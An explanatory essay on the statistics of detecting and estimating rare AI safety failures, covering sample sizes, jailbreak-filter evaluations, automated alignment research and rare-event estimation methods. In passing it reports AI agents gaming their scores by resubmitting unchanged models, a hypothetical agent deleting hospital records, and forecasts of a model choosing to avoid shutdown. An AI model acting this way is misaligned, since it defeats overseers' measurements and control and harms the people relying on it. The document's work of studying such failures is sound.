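*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The two numbers at the start come from the normal distribution and reflect how often the company is willing to be wrong. Using 1.96 gives it a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and using 0.84 gives it 80% power to detect a real effect. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

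If the failure rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, this gives 7.85 × 0.00015 ÷ 0.00005<sup>2</sup>, or about 471,000 tests in each group. If it falls from one in a million to one in 2 million, the result is about 47 million tests in each group.

In both cases the company should expect about 71 failures, 47 without the filter and 24 with it. If the filter does nothing, each failure is equally likely to come from either group, like a fair coin landing heads or tails. It takes about 71 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. The company has to keep testing until it has found that many failures, so if failures are 100 times rarer, it needs 100 times as many tests.

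At one cent a test, detecting that an intervention halves a failure rate of one in 10,000 costs about $9,400. At $300 a test, which is plausible for a long agent task that an expert needs two hours to check, it costs about $283 million. If the initial failure rate is one in a million, the costs rise to $940,000 and $28 billion.

The size of the effect matters even more than the price suggests. The table starts from a failure rate of one in 10,000.

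| Reduction in failures | Tests in each group | Failures expected in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 107,000 | 12 |
| 75% | 174,000 | 22 |
| 50% | 471,000 | 71 |
| 20% | 3.5 million | 640 |
| 10% | 14.9 million | 2,800 |

Many safety benchmarks are too small to detect a halving of the failure rate, even when failures are common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated eight of them with a failure rate that fell from 1% to 0.5%. The formula requires 4,670 prompts per model to detect this drop. Power was 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). When the rate started at 8%, half of the eight benchmarks were large enough.

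A small study will usually miss a useful filter's effect, but it can also exaggerate it. With 400 prompts in each group, the company should expect four failures without the filter and two with it. That difference is far from statistically significant. A significant result would take something like six failures without the filter and none with it, or eight and one. Either result would make a filter that halves failures appear to remove nearly all of them.

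Even these sample sizes may be too low. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another researcher's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small. If the company's study has the same fault, it needs 2.8 to 6.3 times as many tests as calculated.

### Ways to need fewer tests

The company can pair the tests by running the same requests through both versions instead of drawing a separate set for each. This works especially well for a filter, because the model needs to write each answer only once. The company then finds the failures among those answers and checks which ones the filter would have blocked.

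If the filter can remove failures but never add them, every difference between the two versions is in its favour. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that an exact test on pairs needs at least six differences, all in one direction, to be significant at the 5% level. Six fair coins all land the same way about 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of the filter catching at least six failures, the company needs about 158,000 requests, a sixth of the 942,000 it would need without pairing.

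Six catches show that the filter stops some failures, but they don't establish what share it stops with much precision. The company should expect about 16 failures in 158,000 requests. If the filter blocks eight of them, its true catch rate could be from 25% to 75%. The company needs about 96 failures, or 960,000 requests, to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

Pairing helps less when the intervention changes the model itself, as safety training does, because the two versions then write different answers. If most failures come from a few risky requests, both versions will tend to fail on the same ones, so pairing still saves tests. If failures occur at random, the versions will almost never fail on the same request, so pairing saves nothing and the company needs 471,000 pairs.

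An inconsistent grader can also ruin a paired test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses 5% as a typical rate at which Claude or Gemini changes its verdict when regrading the same item. At that rate, grading 158,000 pairs would produce about 7,900 false differences alongside the eight real ones. The rate is probably lower for ordinary requests than for borderline ones, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to be harmless. For a filter, the company can avoid the problem by grading each answer once and using that verdict for both versions.

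**Choosing risky requests.** If all the failures come from the 1% of requests that concern dangerous subjects, the failure rate among those requests is one in 100. The company can then test only those requests and detect a halving of the failure rate with 4,670 in each group instead of 471,000. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) combined this approach with pairing to compare models with and without a safety layer. It calculated that 197 conversations containing a risk would be enough for each model, but only to detect a difference about as large as 50% versus 60% of responses being appropriate.

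This assumes that the company knows where the failures are. If half of them occur elsewhere, a filter that halves failures on dangerous subjects and has no effect on the others reduces the total by only a quarter. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 tests without a failure to show that the other 99% of requests fail no more than once in 100,000. The company would still save tests overall, but far fewer than it hoped.

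Testers who concentrate on a few risky prompts may also overestimate how much evidence they have. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared models on ten prompts, with about 2,460 answers from each model. It treated these answers as only ten observations in the overall comparison, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

**Stopping early.** A company that checks its results as they come in can stop as soon as they are clear, but it has to fix the stopping rule in advance. With a single check at the end, a useless filter has a 2.5% chance of passing the usual 5% test, because half of the test's false positives make the filter look harmful. If the company applies the same test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 10%. A proper sequential design sets a stricter standard for each check. It also requires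 failures to show up soon after each test, or the company would stop before seeing them.

If the company would use the filter only if it stops at least 90% of failures, it needs just 107,000 tests in each group. But if the filter halves the failure rate, a study of that size will miss the effect about 73% of the time. If the study finds no effect, the company can conclude only that it has no good evidence of a 90% reduction, and should not report that the filter does nothing.

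Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend planning for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, with at least 95% power. Their advice is for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, where missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. To detect a halving of the failure rate from one in 10,000 with 95% power, a study needs about 780,000 tests in each group. The researchers also favor lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, but leniency is harder to justify when testing a safeguard, because a false positive means that the company relies on a filter that doesn't work.

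With any of these methods, the company should report how far its study fell short of the size it needed. *Consistency Is Not Correction* does this by dividing the number of tests run by the number required, a ratio taken from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Consistency Is Not Correction* compared methods on 60 tasks but would have needed 157 to reliably detect an improvement on 5% of tasks, so its ratio was 0.38. With 60 tasks, it had about an 8% chance of detecting such an improvement.

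### A vaccine trial built around one rare complication

In 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Trials had not linked it to intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. After release, investigators found about one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999.

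Merck was developing a rival vaccine, RotaTeq, and designed a trial around this one complication. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) explain how the company chose the trial's size in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. If the vaccine did not raise the risk, Merck expected about eight cases among 60,000 infants, half of whom would receive a placebo. That was too few to rule out a modest increase in risk, so Merck aimed to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine raised the risk no more than tenfold. Four cases in each group would have been enough to show this. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of the risk with 80% power would have required about 337,000 infants and, again, about 71 cases.

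The trial also used sequential stopping. Merck planned to enrol 60,000 infants and then add groups of 10,000 until the result was clear or the total reached 100,000. The trial stopped at about 70,000, whereas one of fixed size would have needed about 85,000. Because the size wasn't fixed, nobody knew beforehand how long the trial would take or how much it would cost.

An independent board looked at every confirmed case and could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccinated group had significantly more cases. The designers preferred a false alarm to harming more infants, so they did not correct for these repeated looks. In their simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering the alarm, and one as risky as RotaShield had at least an 85% chance.

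The trial found a similar risk in both groups. With so few cases, losing track of a handful of infants could have changed that result, so staff phoned or visited families on fixed days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of infants. An AI company that compares a few dozen failures needs to be similarly careful about failures its grader misses, especially if the grader misses more in one group than in the other.

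Later evidence shows how slowly rare cases accumulate. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials with 200,594 infants and found only 20 cases of intussusception within 31 days of vaccination, 11 in vaccinated infants and nine in the placebo groups. A simple calculation from these totals can't exclude a risk 2.7 times as high in vaccinated infants as in the placebo groups. Trials of newer vaccines have involved only about 7,000 infants, and *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* concludes that monitoring after release will have to settle the question.

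Researchers can also study only people who had the rare outcome. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccine (Rotavac) in Indian infants* studied children who had already had this bowel obstruction, and compared how often it occurred soon after a dose and at other times in the same children's lives. The researchers calculated that they needed 220 cases to detect a 75% increase in the week after a dose, regardless of the number of healthy infants. This design needs a reliable way to find cases, which hospitals provide for bowel obstructions but AI companies often lack for misuse.

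### A laboratory trial with nine successes

A filter that blocks dangerous answers can prevent only the harm that those answers would have helped to cause. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such answers help. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned some participants access to leading AI models without safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

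Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or increased it to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

The researchers planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI models and 18.8% without, a difference they could have detected with 90% power using about 75 people in each group. The tasks were much harder than expected, and Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered. To detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with 80% power, they would have needed about 635 people, four times as many as took part. An evaluator planning a study of a rare failure runs the same risk, because she has to guess the failure rate before she can calculate how many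 tests she needs.

AI models may still have helped novices despite this result. For such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, such as a fivefold increase, and check whether their results exclude it. The interval in the laboratory trial ends at 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. This finding applies only to models from mid-2025 and to novices with four hours of training in using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

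The researchers did find signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and they had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. People complete intermediate steps often enough to compare the groups, but these steps matter only if they lead to success.

### What Anthropic measured for its filters

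The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced an earlier system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The earlier system had one filter for users' requests and another for the model's answers, both trained on artificial examples written to follow a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues measured its effect on successful attacks, refusals and the amount of computation required.

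The attack success rate is the share of attempts to get past a model's safeguards that obtain harmful information. The model's rate was 86% with ordinary safety training alone. With the filters, it fell to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement, a reduction of about 95%.

The 86% is so high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that had already worked on a version of the model without safety training. On a random sample of prompts from human testers, a similar model with ordinary safety training complied only 14% of the time, and an early version of the filters reduced this to 0.5%. But that early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

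Neither result measures how much the filters reduce failures in ordinary use. That reduction depends on which attacks real users try and how well the filters work against each kind. If attacks like those tested cause half of the failures in real traffic, and the filters stop 95% of those failures but only 20% of the rest, total failures fall by 57.5%. A gap this large is realistic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one safety filter's accuracy fell from 91.0% on one set of prompts to 33.8% on another. Attackers also adapt to a filter once it is in place, so even a test on last month's real attacks may overstate its effect.

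By contrast, Sharma and colleagues measured refusals in 5,000 real conversations. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence that the filters don't inconvenience users, since the same increase would mean 380,000 more refusals a day at 100 million daily requests. A paired analysis might well have found a significant increase. If the filters only ever add refusals, 19 changes in the same direction would be very strong evidence of an effect.

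The filters also raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic puts the figure for the newer system at about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares how well four designs withstood people paid to attack them. It counts a serious weakness when one attack gets useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Refusals in real traffic | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
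|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two filters in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version uses much less computing power than the older design, and this is easy to verify. It may well be more secure too, but that is much less certain because the evidence consists of very few findings. Per attempt, testers found serious weaknesses 3.7 times as often in the older design as in the final version. Yet if the two were equally secure, the final version would still account for at most one of the 14 findings about 15% of the time. This calculation also treats attempts as independent, although one tester may make hundreds of similar ones, and it ignores changes in the rewards and questions between designs.

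The comparison of refusal rates also depends on the starting point. Anthropic compares the final version's rate of 0.05% with the original study's 0.38%. But in the same paper, Anthropic's later version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new designs.

### Automated researchers and ten common failures

A developer that wants to try many interventions needs a separate comparison for each one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deceiving users or flattering them. The agents trained small open models for about half an hour per method, tested the results on three to five benchmarks, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

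Their measure is the share of the safety gap closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raises a model's share of safe answers from 60% to 94%, the method has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the agents averaged 85%, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced researchers, who could not revise them after seeing results.

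Choosing the highest of about 150 noisy scores makes the winning method look better than it is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best would appear about eight points better than average. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

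To guard against such errors, Chen and colleagues also tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are good evidence that the methods do more than raise scores on particular benchmarks.

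These results are not evidence that failures would fall by 85% in ordinary use. Benchmark prompts push a model to fail, and the training may remove the failures this pressure causes but leave rarer ones with other causes. The researchers call their evaluations only proxies for how models misbehave after release, and they did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. They first released the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later gave it a more modest title.

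The agents could compare so many methods because the failures were common on the benchmarks. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary requests, detecting an 85% reduction takes about 125,000 answers from each model, or 19 million for 150 methods. If nobody has built a benchmark for a failure, the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues list such failures among the main obstacles to automating this research, and call for better methods of estimating very low failure rates.

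## Estimating failure rates too low to sample directly

By the rule of three, a company needs about 30 million tests without a failure to show that its model fails no more than once in 10 million requests. It can estimate such a rate from far fewer tests by making failures more common during testing and then correcting for the increase. It can also measure how risky each test request is and extrapolate from the riskiest ones to the much larger number of requests the model will receive in use. Both methods require fewer tests but rely on additional assumptions, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate badly wrong without any visible sign.

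### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, a company draws answers from an unsafe version of its model that fails often. It then gives each failure a weight that reflects how much less likely the real model is to write that answer.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives answer *x* to a request, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the unsafe version does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is a sum over all possible answers, and multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged:

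failure rate = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The last expression is an average over answers from the unsafe version, in which each failure has weight *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*) and every other answer has weight zero. The company therefore draws *n* answers from the unsafe version, adds up their weights and divides by *n*. The unsafe version must be able to write every failing answer that the real model can.

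Suppose the real model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries, usually as a numbered list and sometimes as a paragraph.

| Answer | Real model | Unsafe version | Weight if it is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | – |
| Dangerous list | 0.008% | 30% | 0.000267 |
| Dangerous paragraph | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

In 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, the company should expect about 300 lists and 200 paragraphs. The lists contribute 0.08 and the paragraphs 0.02, for a total of 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is accurate to within about 7%. Matching that precision by sampling from the real model would take 7.5 million answers.

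Now suppose the company uses a different unsafe version, which writes dangerous paragraphs half the time but a dangerous list only once in 100,000 answers. Each paragraph now has a weight of 0.00004 and each list has a weight of 8. In 99 of 100 runs of 1,000 answers, no list appears. The company sees about 500 paragraphs and estimates a failure rate of one in 50,000, with a 95% interval from about one in 53,000 to one in 47,000. This estimate is five times too low, but the narrow interval makes it look reliable. In the remaining run, a single list raises the estimate to about one in 125, which is 80 times too high.

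Statisticians call this method unbiased because its estimates are right when averaged over many runs, but that doesn't help a company that runs it once. If its run includes the list, the company may notice the problem because one answer carries nearly all the weight, but in the other 99 runs nothing in the results looks wrong.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five open models from the Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, with one billion to about 14 billion parameters. They made the unsafe versions without retraining, by adjusting each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) so that it refused less often.

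One answer per request is not enough to reveal rare failures. In one test, each model received 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick it. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until each had answered about 1,000 times, when their order reversed.

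A weak adjustment produces few failures, but a strong one produces failures that the real model would hardly ever write, which leads to the problem with the lists and paragraphs. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose a setting. They also blended the unsafe version with the real model, or let the unsafe version write the opening and the real model write the rest. Both changes bring the sampling probabilities closer to the real model's.

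With 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and say that about 500 are enough to estimate a failure rate around one in 10,000. They found similar reductions for flattery and made-up facts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 20 leading questions for each. The reductions were larger for flattery, which was rarer.

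This is good evidence that the method works for failure rates of about one in 1,000, but weaker evidence for lower rates. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one failure on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failures, where a large overestimate would have been easiest to notice. The researchers report much lower estimates, including five in a trillion for Phi-4, but nobody has checked that figure by ordinary sampling, which would take hundreds of billions of answers to produce a single failure.

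### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of steps, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. The probability of the failure is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities.

Suppose the software agent that might delete a hospital's records opens the records database in one of every 100 sessions. It obtains permission to delete files in one of every 50 of those sessions, and it deletes everything in one of every 200 sessions where it has permission. Multiplying these rates gives one deletion per million sessions.

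Testers can run 10,000 sessions, save the state of the 100 or so in which the agent opens the database, and start 10,000 new runs from those saved states. In about 200 of these, the agent obtains permission. Another 10,000 runs started from those 200 should contain about 50 deletions. The estimated probability of a deletion in an ordinary session is 100/10,000 × 200/10,000 × 50/10,000, or one in a million. With 30,000 ordinary sessions, the testers would have had only a 3% chance of seeing any deletion.

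The estimate is less precise than it would be with 50 independent deletions, because many of the 50 may come from the same few saved sessions. The testers must also choose steps that lie on the way to the failure. If the agent sometimes destroys records by overwriting a backup without opening the database, the testers will discard those sessions after the first step and underestimate the rate.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so testers can copy an unfinished answer and let the model continue each copy separately. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. They group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in a failure, then copy answers in the small groups that seem likely to fail and drop some from the large groups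 that seem unlikely to. Each answer has a weight, which they adjust so that each group's total weight stays the same.

For example, suppose 100 answers start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look suspicious at the first pause. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. The tester also keeps only 50 of the other 98 and raises their weight to 0.0196 each. If five of the suspicious answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or one in 500.

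Liu and colleagues prove that this method is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, so the grouping affects only the precision. They use the model's internal activations to judge which answers look suspicious, without training anything new. But one unexpected failure among the 50 harmless-looking answers would add 0.0196 to the estimate, making it almost 11 times as high. Grouping that misses the early signs of a failure therefore causes the same occasional jumps as a poor sampling distribution.

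With this method, every answer comes from the real model, so if the company later changes its definition of a failure, it can regrade the same answers and get a new unbiased estimate. Using an unsafe version of the model lacks this practical advantage, because a version chosen to produce one kind of failure may hardly ever produce another.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow a related technique from physics. They estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, produces a story that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours harder text. They repeat this while varying how strongly the rule favours hard text, then combine the results and correct for the bias it introduces. The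 paper is a practical guide and leaves safety failures to later work.

Readability comes in degrees, so the program can move towards hard-to-read text in small steps. A grader that only labels answers safe or dangerous gives the program no signal to guide its search until the first dangerous answer appears. Dorman and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a measure that is easier to compute and correlates with the one of interest. This would help only if stories that score higher on it are closer to the failure.

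### One-in-a-billion events in very small models

The lowest rates that researchers have checked come from models far smaller than any chatbot. In 2024, Wu and Hilton posed the problem of estimating how often a model's most likely next token is one particular token when the input is random. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input. To measure the true rates, some as low as one in a billion, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind.

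*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how Wu and Hilton's methods performed. Two of them used importance sampling on the input text. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input that produced the token and so returned an estimate of zero. A third split the model's activations for each input into two parts and recombined the parts across inputs, so 1,000 inputs gave a million combinations. It never returned zero, but it assumed that the two parts were independent, and its overestimates were largest for the rarest events.

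Parulekar and Liu use splitting instead. They measure how far the target token is from being the model's first choice, keep the activations that come closest, make slightly altered copies of them, and repeat with a stricter threshold. Activations are easier to change slightly than text, because changing one word can change the meaning completely. The alterations rely on a statistical description of normal activations. Errors in that description carry over into the estimate, and they caused some of the worst underestimates in the paper.

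To say which method is best, a researcher needs a rule for scoring estimates. Ordinary squared error is useless here, because an estimator that always answers zero would be off by only one in a billion and get a nearly perfect score. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = (true rate ÷ estimate) − ln(true rate ÷ estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits severe failures, but the rule penalizes overestimates very lightly. An estimate 10,000 times too high has a loss of 8.2, only slightly worse than one ten times too low.

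Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. When they penalised both about equally, splitting beat all the earlier methods on two of the models and tied with the best of them on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model might prefer recombination, but a company choosing where to spend a limited safety budget would probably prefer splitting.

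None of the tokens in these tests is a safety failure. The true rates are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

### Running a safety fine-tune backwards

Most of this work estimates how often a single model fails. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares failure rates before and after a safety intervention. The intervention is fine-tuning (extra training) that teaches the open model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code.

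In the main example, the model has to write code that checks whether two secret tokens, such as login codes, match. A plain comparison counts as a failure because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. Both the original and the fine-tuned model usually get this right, and 2,000 samples from each typically contain no failures. Telling the two models apart by counting failures takes a few hundred thousand samples.

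The fine-tune changes the probability of each possible next token. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate the change and apply it in reverse:

ln *p*<sub>α</sub> = ln *p*<sub>original</sub> + α × (ln *p*<sub>original</sub> − ln *p*<sub>fine-tuned</sub>) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the original. Values above 0 give models less safe than either. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed.

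They now need to know how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing answers, so its relative rate of change is the average of theirs. For each of the 124 failures, they can calculate from the token probabilities how fast it becomes more likely as α rises. The average is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, and if the slope stays the same all the way down:

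rate at α = (rate at 4.5) × *e*<sup>slope × (α − 4.5)</sup>

Suppose the slope is 1.5 (an invented figure). The original model's failure rate is then 12.1% × *e*<sup>−6.75</sup>, or 14 in 100,000, and the fine-tuned model's is 12.1% × *e*<sup>−8.25</sup>, or 3.2 in 100,000. Fine-tuning has made failures 4.5 times rarer. Small errors in the slope matter because the extrapolation is long. If the true slope were 10% higher, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 2.3 times too high.

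The researchers tested the method on 41 failure rates that they had also measured by counting, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. Much of the work the method saves is grading. For 29 rates involving short pieces of code, Reichherzer and colleagues drew 50,200 samples but graded only 14,300, because they chose α using ungraded samples. Importance sampling with a graded pilot was slightly more accurate, but it needed 56,100 samples, all of them graded. The difference matters most when an expert has to do the grading.

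For longer code, the comparison was between earlier and later stages of the same fine-tune. The table shows how many times rarer failures became between the two stages, calculated from the results of that comparison. The last column shows the share of the later stage's failing programs that also appeared among the failures of the less safe versions.

| Failure | Reduction by counting | By extrapolation | By importance sampling | Failures reproduced |
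|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak use of encryption | 33-fold | 125-fold | 3,300-fold | 0% |
| Unsafe file loading | 43-fold | 73-fold | 5-fold | 0% |
| Mishandled login tokens | 13-fold | 11-fold | 3.5-fold | 61% |
| Encryption key too short | 80-fold | 52-fold | 94-fold | 94% |
| Unsafe search patterns | 150-fold | 92-fold | 141-fold | 97% |

Importance sampling was closest when the less safe versions wrote nearly all the same failing programs, but it was far off when they wrote none of them. For encryption, it put the later stage's failure rate 77 times too low, and the top of its 95% interval was 2% of the counted rate. Extrapolation was never off by more than a factor of four in the table. But a tester can't fill in the table's last column without first counting the real model's failures, which the method is supposed to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is the best available warning,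 and Reichherzer and colleagues recommend calculating both.

Extrapolation also can't show that a fine-tune made a failure more common, only how much it helped. If the slope is zero or negative, the method gives no estimate, and if it is positive, the formula always gives the fine-tuned model a lower failure rate than the original. The researchers also decided that the method should give no answer if more than half of the graded batch fails. They added this rule after finding a case in which extrapolation would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71, so it still needs testing on new cases.

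Running a fine-tune backwards does not work for an output filter, because a filter does not change the model's probabilities. Ordinary importance sampling could measure a filter's effect with almost no extra work. In the example with lists and paragraphs, suppose the filter blocks every dangerous list but no paragraphs. The company can run the filter on the 1,000 answers it already has and leave the blocked failures out of the estimate. The estimated failure rate falls by 80%, from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000. If the company sampled from the version that hardly ever writes lists, it would usually see only paragraphs and conclude that the filter does nothing.

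### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

The methods described so far mostly estimate the failure rate for a particular request or a fixed set of inputs. Jones and colleagues ask what will happen when a model receives many more requests than anyone has tested. They take the probability that each test request leads to a failure, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

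Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests of a certain kind. The riskiest leads to a failure once in 10,000 answers (10<sup>−4</sup>) and the tenth riskiest once in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>). Roughly one request in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth riskiest, so the riskiest of 100 requests would have a failure rate of about 10<sup>−6</sup>. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If every further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, the company can forecast the failure rate of the riskiest request in a larger set.

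| Number of requests | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The company has seen no request that fails more than once in 10,000 tries, but by the time it has handled 100,000 requests, it should expect to have received one that fails once in 60 tries.

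The reason for expecting such a regular pattern comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They convert each failure probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and use the fact that the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially in a Gumbel distribution:

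ln(share of requests above the score) = *a* × score + *b*

The values of *a* and *b* come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. In the example, the two probabilities have scores of −2.22 and −2.63, which gives *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5. For one request in 100,000, the left-hand side is −11.5, so the score is −1.41 and the probability is 0.017, or one in 60. The reasons for using the Gumbel distribution for this score are an analogy with how language models improve during training and how well it fits the data.

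A forecast based on ten values depends heavily on chance. If the riskiest request in the test had failed once in 32,000 answers instead of once in 10,000, the same two-point calculation would give a forecast of one in 340 instead of one in 60 at 100,000 requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. They used 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was much larger, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell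 curve to all the scores.

To save computing, these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each substance, although a model can reveal the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each request and checked whether a revealing keyword appeared anywhere in them. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest request would fail more than half the time.

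They also forecast whether instructions from a business that uses the model could lead it to a harmful choice, such as avoiding being switched off. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the riskiest instructions was off by 5 percentage points on average. A company would most need a forecast when no instructions in the test sample had made the harmful choice more likely than not, and in those cases it was off by 14 points.

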